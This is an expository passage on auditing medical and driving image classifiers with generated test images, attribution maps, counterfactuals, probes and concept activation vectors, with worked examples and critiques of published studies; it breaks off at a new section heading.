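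Two driving requirements had no failures in ten rounds of 1,000 generated images, which gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. If 82% of those images met the precondition, as was the average for the driving requirements, only about 8,200 tests were informative and the bound rises to 0.04%. Both bounds apply to images from that generator, which may differ from real roads. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that tests of a model alone give limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

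### Faulty test images

Maryam and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unsuitable generated image. Some do not belong to the task at all, like a scribble given to a digit classifier. Others are valid images of something else, like a 9 altered so that people now read it as a 4. Either kind can make the classifier appear to fail.

In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), a skin-lesion classifier missed 1.2% of real melanomas but 17% of generated ones, so an auditor who saw only the generated images would overestimate how often it missed melanomas. The generated images may have lacked signs of melanoma or had artefacts that confused the classifier. Dermatologists would need to inspect them, since *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) cites a study in which generated images of skin disease were often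 medically inaccurate until experts' feedback corrected them.

The better the model, the larger the share of its test failures that are false alarms caused by faulty images. Suppose 5% of test images are faulty and every faulty image causes a failure. If the model fails on 20% of the sound images, about a fifth of all failures are false alarms. If it fails on 1% of the sound images, the share rises to 84%. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a study by Riccio and Tonella in which people judged failure-causing inputs invalid more often when the system under test was of high quality.

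### Passing for different reasons

Two models can pass the same tests while relying on different cues, and realistic test images don't prevent this. Mozumder and colleagues counted it as a success when the mix of features in their generated images closely matched the mix in the training images, but a generator that reproduces the training data also reproduces its shortcuts.

In the earlier ink and pigment example, ink agreed with the diagnosis for 95% of lesions at the training hospital and pigment for 90%. Suppose an auditor fine-tunes a generator on that hospital's melanomas and requires the audited model to refer at least 95% of the generated melanomas. If the images keep the same proportions, a model that uses only ink would just pass and a model that uses only pigment would fail. The test would favour ink, the shortcut, as held-out accuracy did.

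The auditor can fix this by writing the cue into the precondition. If the requirement is to refer melanomas that have no ink, the ink model fails every test. The generator would need examples of such lesions. It might not need many, since Mozumder and colleagues built their digit and face requirements from pairs of features that appeared together in fewer than 1% of the training images. The auditor would also have to suspect ink before writing the test.

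## Showing experts what changes a prediction

Explanation methods search for what produced a prediction, so an expert may notice a cue the auditor did not suspect. An attribution map scores each part of an input by its effect on the output. A counterfactual image is the input altered until the prediction changes. Experts compare it with the original or with another altered version.

### Attribution maps

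The simplest map uses the gradient. For an output $f(x)$ and a pixel value $x_i$, the score is

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

the rate at which the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. Small changes can be misleading. Suppose the output is $\min\{1, x_1 + x_2\}$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure two signs of melanoma and both equal 1. A slight change to either leaves the output at 1, so both signs score zero, although removing both would reduce the output to 0.

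Shapley values avoid this by removing whole parts of the input. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ parts, and let $f(S)$ be the output when the parts in $S$ keep their values and a neutral baseline replaces the rest. The score of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value of part $i$ is the average change in the output from adding that part, over every order in which the parts could be added. In the example, whichever sign comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.5. The scores add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the baseline output, a property called completeness. A photograph has too many subsets of pixels to try them all, so programs such as SHAP estimate the scores.

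*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that the baseline is unavoidable, using a function that returns the same number, say 0.7, for every input. No part of the input affects the output, so every score should be zero, but without a baseline the scores would have to add up to 0.7. The choice of baseline can change the result for a mole. Black is one of the six colours in the dermoscopic ABCD score, so blacking out part of a lesion could add a sign of melanoma.

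Grad-CAM, a popular method for images, works on the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over each map to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then computes

$$M = \max\Big\{0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big\}.$$

These feature maps are much smaller than the photograph, so the enlarged result is blurred.

### Comparing a map with an expert's outlines

Dermatologists recognise basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, by patterns such as ulceration and branching blood vessels. *MultiTask learning AI system to assist BCC diagnosis with dual explanation* (Matas, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to detect it. A dermatologist outlined the patterns on 334 images, and the researchers compared the normalised Grad-CAM values inside and outside the outlines.

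| Prediction | Mean value inside | Mean value outside |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Incorrect | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The difference between inside and outside was statistically significant in 328 of the 334 images. Matas and colleagues conclude that the network focuses on the areas a dermatologist would. The comparison is too weak to support this, because "outside" includes the healthy skin around the lesion, so a network that highlighted the whole lesion evenly would also score higher inside the outlines. An image also has thousands of pixels, and neighbouring ones have similar values, so a significance test on a single image will detect almost any difference. A stricter test would compare the outlined patterns with the rest of the lesion. The lower inside value for incorrect predictions is more useful, because it suggests that a weak match with the outlines could flag cases for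 a second look.

A model can classify correctly even when it matches experts poorly. Duong, Johny and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, tracked the eyes of 22 clinicians as they looked at faces of people with and without genetic conditions. They also covered patches of the images to map which areas affected a classifier's predictions, and compared these maps with where the successful clinicians looked. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) averaged only 0.15, against 0.47 between clinicians and non-clinicians. Two random maps that each cover a fifth of the picture would have an expected overlap of about 0.11. Yet the classifier separated affected from unaffected people in all 16 test images.

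### A map shows where, not what

Suppose a map highlights the border of a mole. The network could be responding to the border's ragged outline, its dark colour or the abrupt end of the pigment, all of which occupy the same pixels. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to recolour the border without changing its outline, or smooth the outline without changing the colour, and compare the outputs. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, distinguish "where" in an image a network is responding from "what" it is responding to there.

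Matas and colleagues have their network label the patterns too, which partly shows what it detected. It found at least one correct pattern in 99% of carcinomas, but only 34% of its labels for the "maple leaf" pattern were right. The pattern labels and the diagnosis are also separate outputs of shared layers, so even a correct label doesn't prove that the diagnosis relied on the pattern.

### Testing the maps themselves

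A saliency map can look sensible but have little to do with the trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and checked whether the maps changed. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same maps after the later layers were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training.

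Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task confounds these tests, and that some failures may come from the images rather than the method. For instance, maps from a trained and a random network could agree simply because every picture has one object in the middle. The test is still useful as a minimum requirement, because a method that fails it on varied images can't support a claim about what the network learned in training. Passing doesn't show that a map is correct.

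Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For moderately rich classes of model, such as neural networks, methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. SHAP is one of these methods. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model.

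An example with one feature shows how completeness can hide a model's behaviour. Let $x$ be the darkness of a lesion, with a baseline of 0, and suppose two models both return 0.2 at $x = 0$ and 0.7 at $x = 1$. Under completeness, darkness must get a score of 0.5 in both. But one model's output may rise steadily, while the other's peaks at 0.8 and is already falling by $x = 1$. If the requirement is that a darker lesion must not get a lower score, the second model fails it. The attribution does not show this failure, but running both models at $x = 1.1$ would. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of defining the question concretely, then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs that answer it.

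The theorem doesn't cover some newer methods. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores the internal parts of language models and uses the scores only to rank those parts, so it is neither complete nor linear. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that this method fails, but the ranking could still be wrong.

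*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that when features are correlated, no feature ranking can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on underspecification, meaning that equally good models can use the features differently. If one training run produces a model that relies on ink and the next produces one that relies on pigment, a ranking that is stable across both must be unfaithful to at least one of them.

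### Stating the hypothesis first

People tend to accept an explanation that matches what they expected. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who sees an attribution map highlight fat in the liver and assumes that the model has learned to recognise fatty liver. The paper proposes writing down a hypothesis of the form "if $A$, then $B$" and testing it on many maps. For melanoma, $A$ could be "the lesion has a blue-grey patch" and $B$ "at least 30% of the attribution falls inside the dermatologist's outline of the patch".

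The simplest measure is the share of cases meeting $A$ that also meet $B$. It treats 31% and 95% alike, so Cinà and colleagues add two others. With $e_i$ for the explanation of case $i$, $e_c$ for the explanation of a reference case that satisfies the hypothesis, and $d$ for a distance between explanations, the first is

$$\text{MD} = \operatorname{median}_i\ d(e_i, e_c).$$

A small value means that most explanations resemble the reference. The second measure is the AUC from using the distance to predict which cases satisfy the hypothesis. A high AUC is weaker evidence than it looks, because the distance and the label it predicts both come from the same explanations.

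The team ran four experiments with SHAP. In the first, on artificial data, the hypothesis concerned an interaction between two of three features. The median distance was 0.20 with the irrelevant third feature included and 0.09 without it, so the auditor has to choose the distance measure as carefully as the hypothesis. On photographs with and without vehicles, a substantial share of the attribution fell on the objects.

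The clearest result came from two language models trained to answer questions about a passage. One was trained only on examples with the answer in the first sentence, and the other on examples with answers spread through the passage. About half of the first model's attribution typically fell on the first sentence, compared with about a tenth of the second model's. The measures correctly distinguished the biased model from the unbiased one.

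In the remaining experiment, a network judged whether the red shape in a picture was big or small relative to the others. It was right 91.5% of the time, but generally less than half of the attribution fell on the three shapes that determine the answer. Cinà and colleagues overstate this result when they say it proves that the network relies on spurious correlations. They added up absolute values, so faint noise over a large background counts heavily. If a shape covers 2% of the picture and its pixels score ten times as high as the others, it receives only 17% of the total. They acknowledge that the method depends on explanations that represent the model faithfully.

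### Counterfactual images of skin lesions

A counterfactual image can show changes of colour, texture and shape that a map can't separate. After the COVID-19 study, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used such images to audit five skin-lesion classifiers:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier
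- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), two smartphone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition

They used dermoscopic images and ordinary clinical photographs of melanomas and benign lesions that resemble them. For each classifier and each type of image, they trained a generator $G(x, c)$ that takes an image $x$ and a target score $c$. Training rewarded it for meeting three conditions:

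1. The new image looks real to a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell generated images from real ones.
2. The classifier gives the new image a score close to $c$.
3. Running the generator again with the original score approximately restores $x$.

The last condition discourages unnecessary changes. In an earlier version of the method, the discriminator compared generated images with real images that had the same score. The generator could then copy any feature common among high-scoring lesions, even one that did not affect the classifier's score. DeGrave and colleagues removed the score from the discriminator so that it assessed only whether images looked real.

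Each lesion yielded one image that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible defects, which left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical lesions usable for all five classifiers. They then viewed the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier was involved or which image it had called malignant. They said which image looked more like melanoma, then listed every difference and its direction. For the first 100 pairs, they typed their own descriptions. The team grouped these into a menu for the remaining pairs, though the dermatologists could still type new ones. Reviewing 20 pairs took about half an hour.

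Many of the attributes matched signs that dermatologists use, but several concerned the skin around the lesion, and the team found no published support for using those.

| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Accepted sign of melanoma? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Yes |
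| Atypical pigment network | Towards malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Blue-white veil | Towards malignant, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | No |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on clinical ones | No |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | No |
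| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant on clinical images | No |

A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier. ModelDerm's exception probably arose because its developers never trained it on dermoscopic images. For one melanoma that ModelDerm missed, the counterfactual suggested that it would have classified the image correctly with a lighter lesion, more redness and less hair.

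Some attributes are hard to place in either group. Brown spots on the skin may indicate past sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guideline uses them for diagnosis. The requirement sheet would list them as unresolved concepts until someone had tested whether they predict melanoma at other clinics.

To confirm a finding, the team needed to change one attribute and nothing else. They could do this reliably for colour, so they shifted the tint of all 20,260 dermoscopic images. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's scores and raised Scanoma's, as expected from the counterfactuals. The largest average change was 0.17, for DeepDerm, which would clearly fail the melanoma sheet's limit of 0.02 for irrelevant changes. Most of the other attributes lack a test of this kind because the team had no reliable way to change them alone, for example by adding or removing a pigment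 network. However, when they retrained the generators, the new counterfactuals differed in the same attributes, which rules out one source of chance.

The dermatologists agreed most with Scanoma about which image looked malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate. Agreement with experts therefore needs to be measured separately from accuracy.

### StylEx and its expert panel

StylEx, the method Lang and colleagues at Google used, tries to change one attribute at a time, whereas the skin-lesion generators could change several at once. The researchers train an image generator using the classifier's outputs, so that the generator's internal coordinates represent what the classifier responds to. They then raise and lower each coordinate, measure the change in the predicted probability, and keep the coordinates that most often change it by more than 0.15.

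Panels of machine learning engineers, social scientists and a medical specialist studied the resulting images for eight prediction tasks. For each task, the table lists one change in an attribute that raised the predicted probability.

| Task | AUC | Attribute | The panel's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract, from eye photographs | 0.873 | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| High long-term blood sugar, from eye photographs | 0.702 | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly new, perhaps a gland disease linked to diabetes |
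| Low haemoglobin, from eye photographs | 0.791 | Thicker eyeliner | Confounded with sex and age |
| Smoking, from retinal photographs | 0.708 | Wider veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure, from retinal photographs | 0.778 | Narrower small arteries | Known association |
| Male sex, from retinal photographs | 0.939 | More visible vessels behind the retina | Contradicts earlier research, perhaps because of the dataset |
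| Abnormal chest radiograph | 0.969 | Enlarged left ventricle | Known sign |
| Black race, from chest radiographs | 0.961 | More conspicuous bones | Possibly bone density, cause unknown |

The known signs are a check on the method. The eyeliner example shows why the panel included people who were not doctors. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner, so makeup can predict the condition without a medical connection. The images show only that eyeliner affects the classifier. Lang and colleagues stress that they can't establish what causes the condition, and treat the panel's readings as hypotheses.

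Experts can find a change hard to name even when they can see it. In the summary of their paper, Lang and colleagues attribute higher "abnormal" scores to underexposed radiographs, but in the results section they attribute them to overexposed ones. For other attributes, the experts could see the change but couldn't describe or explain it. The method also needs standardised pictures, so Lang and colleagues expect it to work poorly on clinical photographs of skin, where backgrounds, lighting and camera angles vary.

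### Realistic images of the retina

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can produce more convincing counterfactuals. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko et al., 2025) uses one to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The method adds some noise to a retinal photograph, then removes it in steps. At each step, the diffusion model makes the picture look more like a real retina, a classifier moves it towards the chosen diagnosis, and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps it close to the original.

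The researchers showed ten ophthalmologists and AI researchers two real images and one generated image at a time. The participants picked out the generated image in 36.3% of trials, compared with 33% expected from guessing. When an older method generated the image, ophthalmologists picked it out 90.4% of the time. In a second study, five ophthalmologists identified disease correctly in 81% of real images and 78% of generated ones. This study used generated images that most participants in the first study had taken for real, so its result applies to the better examples. On cross-sectional scans of the retina, experts could recognise the generated images more often than chance.

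An audit needs more than realistic images. When the ordinary classifier alone guided the process, the lesions added to healthy retinas were hardly noticeable. Ilanchezian and colleagues got clear lesions by adding guidance from a second classifier, which was trained to resist small pixel changes and was slightly less accurate (90.0% against 92.4%). The clear lesions reflect both classifiers, so an auditor who wanted to know what changes the ordinary classifier's answer would also have to look at the faint lesions that were enough to do so.

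The result also depends on $\lambda$. The method added a few small lesions to a healthy retina when $\lambda$ was 0.5 or above, but at 0.2 it added large, bright ones and altered the blood vessels. DeGrave and colleagues similarly cut the weight on restoring the original from 100 to 3 to make the differences visible. Auditors should report how the findings vary with such settings.

### Changes that come together, and changes without names

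Suppose a classifier's score is $2u + 0v$, where $u$ is the darkness of the lesion and $v$ is the pinkness of the skin around it. If a generator raises both by 1, the score rises by 2 and the experts record both differences, but only the change in darkness affected the score. This can happen because the generator is trained to produce realistic images. If dark lesions in the training images usually have pink surroundings, the discriminator may classify a dark lesion on pale skin as fake, so the generator changes both features. Penalizing unnecessary changes reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

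DeGrave and colleagues had a similar problem with darker surrounding skin. They could not tell from the generated images whether the classifiers responded to skin tone or to lighting, because both can darken the picture. The effect was strongest in the SIIM-ISIC classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. Either explanation would be a concern, but a developer might add patients with darker skin if the cause were skin tone and correct the exposure if it were lighting.

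How often experts mention an attribute is also a poor measure of its importance. The count depends on how many images the attribute could apply to and how easily people see it. A faint change in tint could have a large effect on the score but rarely appear in the notes. A cue that is rare in the test images, such as a sticking plaster, may never be mentioned. Free-text answers let the dermatologists describe attributes outside a fixed list, but only those they could notice and put into words.

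An auditor can estimate how much the experts missed by making only the changes they named and measuring the result. Suppose a counterfactual raises a lesion's predicted probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and the experts list only two differences, a darker lesion and an added colour. If making those two changes to the original image raises the probability to 0.5, half of the increase remains unexplained. This test requires a way to edit each attribute separately, which DeGrave and colleagues had only for colour.

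## Measuring what information a layer encodes

An auditor who can read the network's activations can test directly for a named concept, while dermatologists who compare counterfactual images can report only the differences they notice. For example, under the melanoma requirement sheet, a probe on the last 64 activations must detect whether the pigment stops abruptly in four or more border segments, with an AUC of at least 0.85 on new patients.

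### Training a probe

The auditor leaves the network's weights alone and works in four steps:

1. Run the network on a set of photographs and save the activations $a$ that the chosen layer computes for each one.
2. Ask dermatologists to label the concept, here $c = 1$ if at least four segments end abruptly and $c = 0$ otherwise.
3. Fit a simple classifier that predicts $c$ from $a$. The usual choice is logistic regression, $q(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-(u \cdot a + b)})$, where training adjusts only the vector $u$ and the constant $b$.
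4. Test the classifier on photographs of other patients. If one patient's lesions appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by recognising that patient's skin.

The vector $u$ is a candidate concept direction for abrupt borders.

The score depends on the probe as well as the layer. A photograph's pixels already contain the border, so a large enough network could learn to find it from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in the input. A high score from such a probe would be little evidence of what the melanoma network had learned.

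### Selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. Their main task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so "table" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is

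$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | First | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The three probes on the first layer are about equally accurate on real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also memorised most of the random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The first layer gives slightly higher accuracy than the second but much lower selectivity, perhaps because probes can identify words more easily from the first layer.

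The control score may depend on the representation as well as the probe, which would make selectivity harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with 74.5% accuracy on random tags and about 94.3% on real ones. The gap between those scores would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same tag in the control task, so the task may be too easy to resemble real language.

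Images need a different control, because lesions don't recur as words do. If every lesion gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new patients, so every control score is near chance. A useful control keeps some pattern that the probe might use. For example, if one clinic sees more lesions with abrupt borders than another, a probe could score well by detecting which clinic an image came from. To measure this, the auditor can shuffle the border labels among patients of the same clinic, train a second probe on the shuffled labels and compare the scores.

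*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predicted whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's chain of reasoning would recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. Control probes were trained on labels shuffled within each position. The real probes' AUC was higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they had learned more than position.

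### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure both how hard a concept is to learn from a layer and the probe's final accuracy. In their setup, two people have the activations, and one of them also has the labels, which she must send to the other in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits.

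In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without a probe. Both people train the same probe on those labels and use it to compress the next block, then retrain it on everything sent so far. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels } t_i + 1 \text{ to } t_{i+1}),$$

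where $p_i$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Transmitting yes-or-no border labels for 1,000 lesions takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If 100 examples are enough to train a probe on one layer that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, those 100 labels take one bit each and the remaining 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of $100 + 900 \times 0.152 \approx 237$ bits. If another layer needs 500 examples to reach the same quality, the total is $500 + 500 \times 0.152 = 576$ bits. The final probes are equally good, but the first layer encodes the border in a form that is easier to learn.

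Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. They numbered ELMo's layers from 0.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Thousand bits, real labels | Thousand bits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the real tags took little more than half as many bits to encode. A second way of computing the code length, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe, gave similar results. The code lengths were stable across ten probe designs, so an auditor would have less need to tune the probe.

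### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer can compute. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original text, but a reader without the key or unlimited computing power can't use it. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the class of predictors that the observer may use, $Z$ the activations and $C$ the concept. The usable information is

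$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid Z), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid Z) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(C \mid Z)\big].$$

The term $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C)$ is the uncertainty about $C$ that remains with the best predictor in the class $\mathcal{V}$ that doesn't use the activations $Z$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains with the best predictor that does.

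For example, suppose a layer has two activations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each $+1$ if the corresponding half of a lesion is dark and $-1$ if it is not. The lesion is asymmetric if the halves differ, and all four combinations are equally common. Without the activations, the uncertainty about asymmetry is 1 bit. A linear probe can do no better than guess, so the usable information for linear probes is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits. A probe that can multiply the two activations is always right, because $z_1 z_2 = -1$ exactly when the halves differ, so the usable information for such probes is 1 bit. If the next layer computes this product, a linear probe on that layer also recovers the full bit. Processing can therefore increase usable information, although it can never increase information in the ordinary sense.

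The right class of probe depends on the requirement. For the border requirement, the auditor wants to know whether the rest of the network can use the information. If only a weighted sum follows the last 64 activations, a linear probe is a reasonable choice. Before accepting a claim that a layer does not encode the clinic, the auditor should try more flexible probes, because later nonlinear layers might extract information that a linear probe misses.

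### Probes on new data

Like any classifier, a probe can learn a shortcut. Schut (2025) studied this in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, using artificial images of coloured, patterned shapes. Because red shapes were more often triangles, the directions for "red" and "triangle" became entangled. A concept's direction also depended on where the concept appeared in the training images, such as on the left or the right.

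If most lesions with abrupt borders in the probe's training set are also dark, the probe may detect darkness instead. It could then pass the 0.85 threshold at one clinic and fail at another where pale lesions often have abrupt borders, even though the melanoma network is the same. The auditor should collect dark and pale lesions with and without abrupt borders, and report the AUC for each clinic separately.

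### Concept activation vectors

A probe tests whether a concept is present in a layer. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, also measures how the model's output responds to the concept. The auditor collects examples of the concept, such as striped objects, along with random photographs, and trains a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector $v$ is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

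Let $h_k$ be the part of the network that computes the score for class $k$ from the layer's activations. For an image $x$, the sensitivity to the concept is

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v,$$

the rate at which the score rises as the activations move along $v$. The TCAV score is the share of images of class $k$ for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Even a meaningless set of photographs produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues train the vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random photographs. They reject the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test ruled out "dotted" as an explanation for zebra classifications in a layer where it had scored highly.

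The earlier toy network, with output $0.8a_1 + 0 \cdot a_2$, shows how TCAV differs from a probe. A probe can recover the amount of hair from $a_2$, but the output's sensitivity along the hair direction $(0, 1)$ is zero, so the TCAV score is 0. Changing the second weight to 0.5 makes the sensitivity 0.5 for every image and the score 1, so TCAV can distinguish the two networks, which a probe cannot do.

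TCAV can also be wrong. If the hairy lesions in the examples tend to have irregular pigment, the vector might be $(0.28, 0.96)$. In the network that ignores hair, the sensitivity is then $0.8 \times 0.28 = 0.224$ for every image, and the TCAV score for "hair" is 1. The significance test would not detect this, because the same correlation tilts the vector in every run. Schut similarly found that entanglement with "triangle" raised the score of "red" for the class of striped triangles. The score also ignores the size of the sensitivity, so a negligible positive effect counts as much as a large one.

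Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were correct to varying degrees, then removed the captions to see how much accuracy depended on the picture. The scores closely matched the results. When 50 online workers used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

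In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm associated with more severe disease also pushed images towards the "mild" grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor who reviewed the results said she would want the network to give this sign less weight for the mild grade.

### Checking a rule between concepts

An auditor who has a detector for each concept can test whether a network's internal information obeys a logical rule. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, checked two object detectors against the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. In driving, an object detector that recognises an arm but reports no person may be missing a partly hidden pedestrian.

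They attached linear probes to the detectors' inner layers to find eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles at each position. If $r$ is the confidence that a pixel shows a body part and $s$ the confidence that it belongs to a detected person, one version of the rule has the truth value

$$T = 1 - r + rs.$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $s = 0.2$, $T$ is 0.28, which suggests a missed person. If $s$ rises to 0.95, $T$ is 0.955. Averaging these values over an image gives a consistency score, and thresholding them gives an alarm. Neither requires anyone to label the people in the image.

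The rule, used as an alarm for images with missed people, reached an AUC of about 0.70 for the smaller detector, EfficientDet, and 0.63 for the larger one, Mask R-CNN. Schwalbe and colleagues highlight a setting that catches at least 98% of EfficientDet's faulty images, with at least 60% of alarms correct. However, their other scores suggest that nearly 60% of the images were faulty for this detector, so raising an alarm on every image would do almost as well. Another setting makes at least 95% of alarms correct but may catch only a tenth of the faulty images.

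The rule was more useful for finding types of failure. In the images with the lowest consistency, EfficientDet missed people whose faces were slightly hidden, and Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse people's features with those of animals and puppets. A violation can also come from a poor probe. The best wrist probe's output had an overlap of only 0.18 with the labelled wrists.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for small image changes that make a network break a rule such as "a stop sign must be octagonal". The search could find an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign although its octagon probe no longer responds. This is a position paper, so the claimed benefits remain untested.

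### Concept directions from captions

Labelling concepts takes expert time. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoid most of it by using CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. They average the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" to get a direction $q$ for "metallic". They then translate the audited network's activations $a$ into CLIP's space with a linear map, $r(a) = Ma + d$, fitted on about 21,000 photographs.

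A typical rule is that if the network predicts "truck", wheels must be more strongly present than ears. The researchers derived 522 such rules for ten object classes. The truck rules usually held on test photographs, except those involving "text".

They also tried to prove rules for whole ranges of activations. Let $B$ contain every combination of activations within the ranges seen for images that the network calls trucks. A solver computes

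$$\max_{a \in B}\ (Ma + d) \cdot (q_{\text{ears}} - q_{\text{wheels}}) \quad \text{with the network predicting "truck" at } a.$$

If the maximum is negative, the rule holds throughout $B$. The audited network's last layer is linear, so each calculation took at most a few seconds.

$B$ also includes combinations that no photograph would produce, so a violation may be irrelevant in practice. A proof can also be uninformative if wheels outweigh ears everywhere in $B$, because the rule then holds whether or not the network uses wheels to recognise trucks. The auditor can check for this by removing the "truck" condition and solving again.

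Every result also depends on how well CLIP matches words to images. Dankworth and Schwalbe warn that this matching may be imprecise for visually similar terms, such as "circle" and "octagon". Dermatology auditors would first have to show that the vision-language model can distinguish a pigment network from streaks.

The translation could also help locate faults. Mavridou and colleagues suggest checking which concepts appear in the translated activations of a misclassified image. If "metallic" is missing for a truck, the fault probably lies in the earlier layers, but if it is present, the fault is more likely in the later layers.

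### Race in medical images

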